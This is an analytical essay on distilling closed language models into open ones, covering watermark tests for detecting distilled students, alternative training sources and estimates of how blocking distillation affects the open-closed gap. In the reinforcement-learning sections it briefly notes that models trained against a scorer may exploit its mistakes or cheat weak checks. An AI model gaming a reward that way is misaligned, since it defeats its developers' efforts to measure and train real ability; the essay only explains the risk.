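The test asks whether a model uses more green tokens than chance would explain. Without the watermark, about half of $n$ tokens should be green. If the tester counts $G$ green tokens, the surplus in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{G - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

Suppose the student chooses green tokens 52% of the time. In 400 tokens, that is 208 green ones and $z$ is 0.8, which a model not trained on watermarked text would reach in about one test in five. In 10,000 tokens, it is 5,200 green ones and $z$ is 4, which such a model would reach in about one test in 30,000. A weak signal can therefore become strong evidence if the tester collects enough text. This calculation assumes that ordinary text is half green and that the tokens are independent, so a careful tester would also run the test on models that can't have been trained on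 watermarked text.

Ma and colleagues use a different kind of mark, similar to the invented streets that mapmakers once added to catch copyists. Their rewriting model inserts a secret association between a trigger and a particular response into 10% of the teacher's traces. A student trained on the traces tends to give that response when someone later presents the trigger, which other models would not be expected to do.

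They compared this with four earlier watermarks, running 100 trials for each student with 20 test questions per trial. The false-alarm rate is how often the test detected the mark in a model that hadn't learned from the teacher. Without a watermark, the teacher scored 88.8% on GSM8K.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Detected in Llama-3.1-8B | Detected in Llama-3.2-3B | Detected in Qwen2.5-1.5B | Highest false-alarm rate |
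|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 88.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Hidden wave in the probabilities | 69.0% | 6% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Favoured list of tokens | 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 1% |
| Messages inserted into the text | 88.8% | 100% | 52% | 100% | 2% |
| Secret association (Ma and colleagues) | 91.0% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 2% |

The first method flagged every student, but it also flagged nearly every model that wasn't a student, so a positive result was not evidence of distillation. The green-token method (the favoured list) failed completely on the two Llama students. That doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that watermarked text leaves detectable traces in models trained on it, because the answers to 20 questions may not contain enough text to reveal a faint preference.

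Ma and colleagues' test produced no false alarms with only five questions. But a test that makes no mistakes in 100 trials could still have a true error rate of up to about 3%, and these trials covered only three innocent models. If the rate were 1% and a provider tested 500 open models, it would wrongly accuse about five developers. A provider could reduce this risk by planting two unrelated marks and accusing a developer only if the test found both. If each mark had an independent error rate of 1%, the test would wrongly find both in an innocent model once in 10,000 tests.

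A watermark would also strengthen the case for sanctions, because officials can't easily tell whether a company that buys access through resellers has stopped distilling. If they could test each new model for recent watermarks, a developer that had stopped could show it. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark in July about watermarks in Chinese models implies that the government already runs some tests of this kind.

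Correctly detecting a watermark in a student model can support a charge of unauthorised distillation, but it doesn't show how the developer got the text or how much the student gained from it. People publish what Claude and GPT write, so a student might pick up a general watermark from the web, just as some models learned there to call themselves ChatGPT. A provider could reserve a particular mark for accounts it suspects, since that text is much less likely to reach the web. The student's gain would still be unclear. Ma and colleagues' mark was easy to detect although only a tenth of the traces carried it, and a developer might have trained on marked text that hardly improved its model.

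Open models are easy to test, because anyone can download one and ask it as many questions as they like. But a provider can normally test a model only after its release. By then other people have downloaded it, and they can keep using their copies whatever the test finds.

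## What can open developers use instead?

An open developer that loses Claude or GPT as a teacher can still use reinforcement learning, other open models, human experts and AI-written text from the web. In mathematics and programming, these sources probably supply most of what a closed model would. They work less well in fields where only closed models are competent, such as research-level physics, because the developer has to find its first correct solutions without a closed model's help.

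### Learning from automatic checks

R1-Zero learned to reason without a teacher's solutions. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes, DeepSeek gave its V3 base model problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and the model wrote 16 attempts at each. A program compared mathematical answers with the known ones and ran code against test cases. Attempts also earned a reward for using the required format. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, training adjusts the model in proportion to

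$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and right answers score 1 while wrong ones score 0. Each right attempt then gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

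R1-Zero was nearly as good as the finished R1 at competition mathematics and better at graduate-level science, but it was a poor product.

| What the test measures | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 46.6 | 83.3 |
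| Quality of chat answers (AlpacaEval 2) | 24.7 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added worked examples, more fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning in which another model scored answers for helpfulness. DeepSeek trained that scoring model on 66,000 pairs of answers that its own V3 model had compared, so it didn't need a closed model for this step.

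Reinforcement learning works less well where no program can check the answer. A model trained for long against another model's scores may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes instead of writing better, so DeepSeek used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. Slow checks also limit reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did little of it on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 was not much better than V3 at those tasks.

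### How much does a teacher's head start matter?

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that cutting Chinese developers off from American models would not hamper them much. Millidge thinks a teacher model's answers mostly shorten the start of training, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the student model's own attempts. R1-Zero had already shown that a developer could train without a teacher, though less efficiently.

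In Millidge's fallback for a developer without a teacher, the model attempts each problem many times, and the developer fine-tunes it on the correct attempts and repeats the process. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, each correct solution takes $1/p$ attempts on average. Collecting 10,000 of them would take 100,000 attempts at a 10% success rate, a million at 1%, and 100 million at 0.01%. The method therefore takes far more compute for a skill the model almost entirely lacks than for one it partly has.

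Millidge thinks getting the first few successes is rarely the main obstacle. It is harder to build varied tasks with accurate checks that the model can't cheat, and developers have to do this with or without a teacher model. This is probably right for leading developers working on mathematics and programming, where their models already solve many problems. It fits the agent experiments by Raoof and colleagues less well, because reinforcement learning alone raised their small model's score by less than one point.

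### What an open teacher can do that a closed one can't

A developer can run an open model on its own computers and read the probability it assigns to every token. This allows on-policy distillation, in which the student writes an attempt and the teacher scores each token of it. For a token $y_t$ that the student has written, the penalty is

$$\log p_{\text{student}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)$$

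The penalty is zero if both models gave the token a probability of 50%, and about 4.6 if the student gave it 50% but the teacher gave it only 0.5%. The average penalty over the student's own writing is the reverse KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares the method to a chess coach who grades every move. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the player learns only who won, and in ordinary distillation, the player watches a grandmaster reach positions that a novice rarely would. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and failed to account for melting. A larger Qwen model penalised the words where the reasoning went wrong, but not the incorrect final answer, which followed predictably from them.

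The method can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The table shows Alibaba's results for a small Qwen3 model that had already been trained on text from a teacher model.

| Further training | GPU hours | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.0 | 55.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 74.4 | 63.3 |

Thinking Machines then raised a similar model's AIME score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 questions. It estimated that ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have needed about 2 million questions. These figures exclude the cost of training the teacher, which a developer can avoid by downloading a model that is already trained.

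Closed providers give out few token probabilities or none, so a developer can't normally use Claude or GPT this way. An open model from another company may not work either, because the standard method needs teacher and student to share a vocabulary. Many developers therefore use their own models as teachers. They use reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other skills. A single student model then attempts tasks in all these fields, and the specialist in each field scores its attempts. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek used more than ten such teachers for V4.

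The main difficulties are training the specialists and finding memory for them. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve specialists with 250 billion parameters each. These were too big to keep on the AI chips together, so the developers stored them in ordinary memory and loaded each one when it was needed to train the student.

This combines skills that the specialists already have, so it can't add a skill that none of them has. A higher-scoring teacher may not help either. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on-policy distillation works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher offers something the student hasn't already seen in training.

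### Developers who already learn from Chinese open models

The best-documented American case is Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. The company began Inkling's post-training by fine-tuning it on text from open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This took a small fraction of the computing power, and most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with over 30 million attempts.

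| What the test measures | Kimi K2.5 (a teacher) | Inkling | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Fable 5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 29.4 | 29.7 | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 87.9 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.8 | 77.6 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 51.3 | 63.8 | 82.7 | 84.6 |
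| Following unfamiliar instructions (IFBench) | 70.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 63.5 |

Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on three of these tests and clearly beat it on the other two, so an open teacher did not cap its performance. It was still far behind Fable on most of the five. That gap doesn't show how much a closed teacher would have helped, because Inkling was Thinking Machines' first major training run. The company also ran some of the tests with its own software and took some rivals' scores from their developers, so small differences mean little.

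Chinese developers do this too. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on answers from its updated R1, and the small model scored 86% on the 2024 AIME. Millidge says Chinese companies also distil each other's models, but gives no examples. Developers copy published methods as well as answers. NVIDIA's training software includes a guide to one such method, *Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation (MOPD)*, which credits Xiaomi with introducing it.

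Replacing one open teacher with a better one is hard. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast, Lambert and Brand say that the best public fine-tuning data for reasoning still comes from the older QwQ-32B, despite many attempts to use newer models. Lambert isn't even sure that full reasoning traces from Claude would make an Olmo model smarter.

Open developers can probably replace a closed model's grades more easily than its reasoning. If 30 million attempts were 50,000 tokens each, having a closed model grade them at a hypothetical $10 per million tokens would cost $15 million. Lambert thinks the real cost would be prohibitive for the strongest models, and that a developer's own specialised grader might work just as well. For Inkling, Thinking Machines used one automatic grader that scored answers against a checklist and another that searched the web to verify their claims.

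### Paying people to write the answers

Human experts can supply worked solutions in fields where no open model is competent. Millidge says American developers already rely on them heavily, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which earn billions of dollars by paying specialists to solve problems and write down their reasoning. In Millidge's view, Chinese firms distil the resulting American models instead because models are vastly cheaper than people and less trouble to manage.

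Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and needs two hours to write a solution, while a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 25,000 tokens per solution. Ten thousand solutions would then cost $2 million from experts and $2,500 from the model. Difficult material can take experts far longer. Epoch AI reports that experts spent an average of more than 40 hours reviewing each problem in the physics benchmark CritPt, which would cost more than $4,000 per problem at the same rate. A leading developer could probably afford to pay experts for a few important skills, but not for everything it now gets from models.

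Expert solutions may also be worth less as training data than they cost. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that people often leave out the steps where they check their work or reconsider an approach, which a reasoning model needs to learn. Experts may therefore be more useful for writing hard problems with checkable answers. Lambert says that finding good problems is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning set.

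Chinese developers seem to be starting to buy such material. When Lambert and Brand visited the companies in April 2026, they were surprised by how little outside data the companies used. By July, they were hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of developers who wanted to buy. Brand cautioned that what the companies had told them might not be reliable.

### What is already on the web

A developer can also train on AI-written text that other people have published, including datasets of reasoning traces. The main expense is collecting and filtering the text, and no provider can cut off access to copies that developers already have.

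Text from other models in the pretraining data may explain part of R1-Zero's success. Its base model, V3, was pretrained on text that included some of OpenAI's answers and a lot of worked reasoning. DeepSeek says the worked reasoning helped the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to strengthen. R1-Zero therefore shows that a developer can do without querying a teacher model directly, but not that it can do without other models' text altogether. Millidge has similar doubts about a recent Microsoft model that the company said had learned to reason from scratch, because reasoning traces are now all over the internet.

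The drawback is that the developer can't choose the questions. The web has plenty of solved programming exercises, but probably far fewer good solutions to problems that only the newest closed models can solve.

### When only closed models have the skill

CritPt is a good test of these substitutes, because open models do much worse on it than on most benchmarks. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian et al., 2025) describes 71 challenges that more than 50 physicists wrote from their own research. Each challenge is about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. A program checks the answers, which are unpublished and hard to guess, such as long decimals or complicated formulas.

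When the CritPt benchmark came out in September 2025, the best model, GPT-5, solved 5.7% without tools. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, released that November, scored 9.1% on an early leaderboard reported by The Decoder. In April 2026, the three leading open models scored between 4% and 12%, and GPT-5.5 scored 27%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The best open model had overtaken the closed models of about five months earlier, but the top closed score had tripled in the meantime. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 35.7%, according to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*.

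Open models are closer to the frontier in some other areas. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which covers ordinary professional work, the open Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,856 and the leading Claude model scored 1,866, which is well within the margin of error. The gap looks wider in tax work, as it does in physics. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, the best Claude model passed 10.8% of attempts, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash passed 1.2%, and Kimi K3 passed none. Surge sells expert data, so it has an interest in finding such weaknesses.

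An open teacher that solves 12% of these physics problems can't show a student how to solve most of the rest. Reinforcement learning might still make progress, but a model that averages 4% probably solves a few problems some of the time and never solves most of them. It would learn nothing from the problems it never solves, however often it tried. If it instead solved every problem 4% of the time, it would have about a 48% chance of at least one success on each in 16 attempts.

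The developer could begin with easier steps. Zhu and colleagues divided their challenges into 190 smaller tasks, and models did better on these. A developer could pay physicists to write many such problems, train a model on them by reinforcement learning, and then move on to whole projects. A closed model would save much of that time and expense by immediately supplying correct solutions to the problems it can solve. Lambert thinks samples from a closed model can gain an open developer "a few months" in a niche like this.

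### Can one open model pass the skill to the others?

Most open developers may not need access to the closed model. If one developer distills a skill from Claude into a model and releases it, the others can distill the skill from that model. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes skills passing from American closed models to Chinese open models and then to American developers, and gives Inkling as an example of the last step.

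Every step in this chain has happened somewhere, but nobody has traced one skill through all of them. Anthropic says Moonshot collected millions of Claude's answers, and Inkling learned from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but we can't tell from this how much of what Inkling learned came from Claude. The White House says Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable, but Lambert thinks Fable came out too late to have had much effect on K3.

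A skill may weaken as it passes from one model to the next. If each student kept 80% of its teacher's gain, the second student in a chain would keep 64% of the original gain. Reinforcement learning can make up the loss, as it may have done for Inkling, which beat Kimi K2.5 at command-line tasks. To learn a new skill this way, the student only needs to pick up enough from its teacher to succeed occasionally.

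Chains make blocking much harder, because a single failure can help everyone. Suppose six open developers each have only a 20% chance of getting enough of a closed model's answers to learn a new skill. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^6 \approx 74\%$$

The other five would still have to wait for that developer to train and release its model, so blocking would delay them even when it failed to stop the skill from spreading.

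## How much wider would the gap between open and closed models become?

The gap between open and closed models, now three or four months, would probably widen by two to four months if closed providers could stop open developers from getting any of their models' answers. This estimate is rough because nobody has measured the effect, and it depends heavily on how well other sources can replace the closed models. The crackdown of autumn 2026 is the closest thing to a test, but it is too recent to settle the question.

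### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as an open model to when the open model's weights became public. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Open model | Developer | Weights public | Lag at release |
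|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 days |

R1's lag runs from 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released the preview of o1, and Kimi K3's runs from 23 April 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

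Epoch AI found a similar gap using its own Capabilities Index. From January 2026 to its spring analysis, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. A Mozilla report covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also gives a four-month gap for Chinese open models. Over a longer period, the gap has usually been wider. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, open and closed together, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

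### Why months and points disagree

Open models can be 8 points behind closed models but only four months behind, even though 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two figures cover different parts of the closed models' progress. The lag in months is counted from the day a closed model first reached the open model's score, while the gap in points is the difference between that score and the best closed score today.

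Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. The best closed model on sale, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about 6 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew by a quarter, to almost 8 points. Measured in time, K2.6's lag had grown by only three days.

Closed models also improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the lag a lot. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from early August until mid-November, when a new one scores 153. An open model released at the end of January would be almost six months behind if it scored 149, but two and a half months behind if it scored 151. Epoch AI's error range for K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a change of a month or two in a single model's lag may only reflect measurement error.

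The gap in points also depends on how fast closed models improve. By Raschka's figures, the top closed score passed Ergo's score in June and K3.1 Pro's, which was 14 points higher, 84 days later. Over the next 93 days, the top closed score rose by 31 points. If closed models keep improving at the faster rate, an open developer that stays three months behind will fall further behind in points.

Different indexes also rank the same models differently. In the spring, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum comment, pointed out that Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K2.6 slightly above Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two and a half months old. Epoch AI's index puts K2.6 almost 4 points below Opus 4.6. Assessments of Kimi K3 also differed. Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models, such as Claude Fable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations'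 *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Fable 5 was 37 days old when Moonshot announced K3, as scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot's claim would therefore put the gap at about five weeks, while Raschka's method gives more than three months.

Benchmarks might also overstate the ability of distilled models in particular. The White House said in April that such models only appear comparable on select benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. If the White House is right, the true gap is wider than the indexes suggest, and part of the drop in open models' scores after blocking would not reflect a loss of ability.

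Lags measured at release also leave out how the gap grows between releases. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro 100 days later, so unless another open model had overtaken K3 in the meantime, the gap grew to 195 days before it dropped to 64. The gap can therefore double or shrink by two-thirds within a few months without any change in the underlying rate of progress.

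All these figures cover only models sold to the public. The forum commenter estimated that Kimi K2.6 was less than two months behind those models, but about six months behind if Anthropic's Mythos was counted, because Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February.

### How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

Open developers stay this close with far less computing power. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the overall US advantage over China in computing power at nine to one. Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release.

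Something must make up for most of that disadvantage, and Epoch AI thinks distillation is part of it. It tentatively puts the saving from distillation at several-fold, but not tenfold. It is more sceptical that copying published ideas helps much, because copying is slow. Academics took seven months to get fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Even a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run.

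Other people have given opinions without numbers. The US official who knew about the July talks in Chengdu called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. The Commerce Department raised the practice with Chinese regulators at those talks. The two people close to Chinese developers listed distillation as one of five factors. Each side has a motive for its view, since Washington was pressing China to act and the developers want credit for their own work.

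In the LessWrong forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese models' abilities into those built with domestic computing power, researchers and data, and those derived from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models in research. They want to know whether China would catch up if American companies deliberately slowed down. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large influence and is relatively fixable.

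Their division matters for blocking too, because a measured lag doesn't show which kind of ability a developer's model has. Suppose two developers are both four months behind, and one relies on its own data while the other relies on Claude's answers. If Anthropic cut them both off, only the second would fall further behind.

In May 2026 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said that good quantitative analysis of distillation's contribution was lacking. None seems to have appeared since.

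### Turning a compute saving into months

A simple model can at least put these opinions in the same unit, "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for efficiency. A new training method that gets the same results with half the chips doubles effective compute.

Suppose the best closed models' effective compute grows $g$-fold a year. A developer that is $L$ months behind has the effective compute the closed models had $L$ months ago, which is today's figure multiplied by $g^{-L/12}$. If distillation multiplies the developer's effective compute by $m$, losing it divides that amount by $m$. The new lag $L'$ then satisfies

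$$g^{-L'/12} = \frac{g^{-L/12}}{m}$$

and the gap widens by

$$L' - L = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ months}$$

There doesn't seem to be a current published figure for $g$, but Epoch AI's estimates for individual models allow a rough one. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$, roughly a fourfold increase each year. DeepSeek's R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, took about a fifth as much computing power to train and scored 139 on Epoch AI's index against GPT-4's 126. Training efficiency must therefore have risen at least 2.4-fold a year, although some of that gain may have come from text that closed models wrote. Multiplying the two rates gives a $g$ of about 10.

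Grok 4 may be a poor guide, because Epoch AI thinks xAI used its computing power inefficiently. GPT-5 scored higher with only about three times GPT-4's computing power. If GPT-5 represents the closed models, their computing power grew by only 1.6-fold a year and $g$ is about 4. But closed models have recently been improving faster, so the table also includes a higher value of $g$. The table shows how many months the gap would widen.

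| Growth in effective compute per year | m = 1.5 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3.5 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 30-fold | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

If progress is faster, the same loss in ability amounts to fewer months, because the closed models would have taken less time to gain the same factor. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI models can complete doubles about every four months, or grows eightfold a year. That is close to 10, but it measures task length, not computing power, so it can't be used for $g$.

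The same formula gives a check on the rival estimates. If $g$ is 10, a developer with a tenth of the computing power and no other advantage would be 12 months behind. The actual lag was about four months, so open developers were making up about eight months through all methods combined. If distillation is the main reason, it accounts for more than four of those eight months. If it is one of five equal factors, it accounts for 1.6 months. If it triples effective compute, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", it accounts for 5.7 months.

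These figures assume that a developer that loses Claude or GPT has nothing else to learn from. It could turn to substitutes, so $m$ should measure only the advantage of closed models' answers over the next-best source. If Claude's answers triple a developer's effective compute and an open model's answers double it, then $m$ is 3/2, or 1.5, and the gap widens by 2.1 months if $g$ is 10 and 3.5 months if $g$ is 4. The estimate of two to four months comes from this calculation. The doubling is a guess, but a fairly cautious one given the experiments in which open teachers did as well as closed ones.

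### What the calculation leaves out

Under the formula, the gap would widen once, as open developers released models trained without closed models' answers, and then stay at its new size. It would keep growing only if something else changed, such as closed firms using their best models to speed up their own research. Epoch AI expects this speedup to become much larger within a few years.

A single value of $m$ also hides large differences between skills. $m$ may be close to 1 in competition mathematics, where automatic checks and open teachers work well, but it could be much higher in research-level physics, where open models solve few problems. Open models' average index score might then fall by the equivalent of two months while their lag in a few valuable skills grew by a year.

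Distillation mostly saves computing power on the final model, but MiniMax and Zhipu spend more on experiments than on final training runs. If a developer uses a third of its computing power on the final run, and losing its teacher model triples the computing power that run needs, its total requirement rises by 67%, not 200%. With $m$ at 1.67 instead of 3, the gap widens by 2.7 months instead of 5.7. The real effect could be larger, since a developer without a teacher would probably need more experiments too.

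The value of $m$ may also be falling. Lambert expects closed models' answers to matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning and open models become better teachers. Developers would also adapt to a cut-off. AsiaOne reports that the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that relying heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. If they are right, a cut-off would hurt most in the first year or so, and some developers might eventually be better off for having built their own data and methods.

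Finally, the calculation assumes that blocking works completely. If some developers still get enough answers to learn a new skill and then release their models, $m$ overstates how much other developers lose.

### Did the 2026 crackdown widen the gap?

So far the measured gap has narrowed. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when it was released in July, before Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, about three weeks after Anthropic reported that its new methods had sharply reduced what distillers obtained.

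K3.1 Pro is weak evidence of the crackdown's effect, though, because Moonshot could have gathered most of the answers it wanted from Claude and GPT-6 Astra before the defences improved. Ergo's lag of 175 days is also weak evidence, because Amazon is American and the crackdown was aimed mainly at Chinese companies.

The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5, which one source blamed partly on distillation safeguards, is better evidence. After missing its November date, Zhipu hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, according to The Business Times. That is a delay of about a month, and the safeguards seem to have caused only part of it. Even the full delay is shorter than the two to four months calculated above, which makes sense if distillers could still get answers from Gemini and other models. But this evidence comes from one anonymous source and covers only one model, which hasn't come out yet.

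Zhipu also softened the effect of the delay by releasing GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the gap will widen less than one would expect from the delay to GLM-5.5.

From here on, the American rule on overseas data centres will make the effect of the safeguards hard to isolate. Under the rule, a foreign data centre that wants American chips needs a licence if it gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). An H100 can do about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate 750 of them would need over seven months to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's model from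 January:

$$\frac{5.8 \times 10^{24}}{750 \times 0.4 \times 10^{15}} \approx 1.9 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds} \approx 224 \text{ days}$$

Overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to Kimi K3, according to KIberblick, which cites The Information. If Moonshot lost them altogether, Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, while Zhipu has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips, according to Constantin. The two companies could therefore fall behind by different amounts even if the safeguards affected them equally.

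Closed firms' release timing further complicates the comparison, because holding a model back shrinks the measured gap and releasing one a few weeks early makes the gap in points jump.

The lag in each skill would be better evidence of what is slowing open models than the average lag. Less computing power should slow a developer in almost everything, including mathematics. Losing closed models' answers should slow it most in the skills where open models are the weakest teachers, such as research-level physics and some long agentic tasks. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 are a few months behind in mathematics but much further behind than their predecessors were in those other skills, the safeguards are a more likely cause than a shortage of computing power.

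## Who would be held back, and what would be lost or gained?

Tighter controls on distillation hurt developers who obey the rules more than those who break them. A university that honours a provider's terms can no longer use the closed model as a teacher at all, while a company that buys access through resellers keeps the outputs it collects before the provider closes the accounts. The main benefits of the controls are that they slow Chinese developers and delay dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download. If open models fell a few months further behind, they would be a weaker check on the leading firms but would still be useful for most purposes.

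### Developers who follow the rules

Lambert wrote in Interconnects in May 2026 that the ban on training competing models had "largely gone unenforced". Before the Chinese cases, Lambert knew of only one prominent instance of a provider restricting a company's accounts. Lambert thinks most start-ups and research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. This fits Musk's testimony that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

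Suppose training on a closed model's answers would put any open developer three months ahead. A start-up that obeys the provider's terms gains nothing, while an evader gains three months, as does a university whose use the provider quietly tolerates. If better defences cut the evader's gain by two-thirds, its advantage over the start-up falls from three months to one. But if the provider also closes university accounts, the university loses all three months, because it won't come back under a false name.

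The start-up may still lose indirectly, because many American open developers now distill from Chinese models. Lambert says Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from them. Sequoia Capital points out that when Thinking Machines trained Inkling, it could lawfully distill from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 but not from GPT or Claude. If blocking delays Moonshot's models, American developers will have to wait longer for the best models they can lawfully distill from.

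Lambert's essay "The distillation panic" is mostly about what the US government might do next. Lambert wants providers to block fake accounts and the extraction of hidden reasoning, but would call these "jailbreaking or abuse" because "distillation attack" makes an ordinary technique sound criminal. Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright, but fears vague rules that only large companies can afford to interpret. For instance, a laboratory might use GPT to write the first training examples for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, use that model to prepare a much larger dataset, and train a new model on that dataset. Nobody can say for certain whether the new model is distilled from GPT, so a cautious university might drop the project.

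Lambert thinks the worst outcome would be rules that effectively stopped Americans from using Chinese open models built with distilled data. Western academics and small companies would have no immediate substitute, and building a widely adopted new model takes more than six months. Meanwhile, researchers would move to closed platforms or other subjects. Chinese developers would probably keep distilling.

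The House bill would not do this, since its penalties apply only to foreign companies. But the fear was reasonable. By July, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models.

### Proposals to open the channel

In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, a July 2026 Stratechery essay, Ben Thompson instead proposed a law that would declare the collection of training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. Thompson argues that the closed firms built their own models by distilling the open internet, and that stopping others from querying an API is nearly impossible. Because American open developers obey the terms, they fall behind Chinese ones and end up "distilling the distillation".

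Lambert is sympathetic to this conclusion but rejects Thompson's claim that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important. When Lambert and Brand discussed the essay on their podcast, Lambert worried that people who fear distillation would quote that claim and ignore the proposal.

The proposed law would also make it harder to keep closed models' abilities from Chinese companies. If an American start-up lawfully distilled Claude and published the result, a Chinese developer could download the new model and learn from it. The law might also achieve less than Thompson hopes, because a provider could still hide its model's reasoning or raise its prices.

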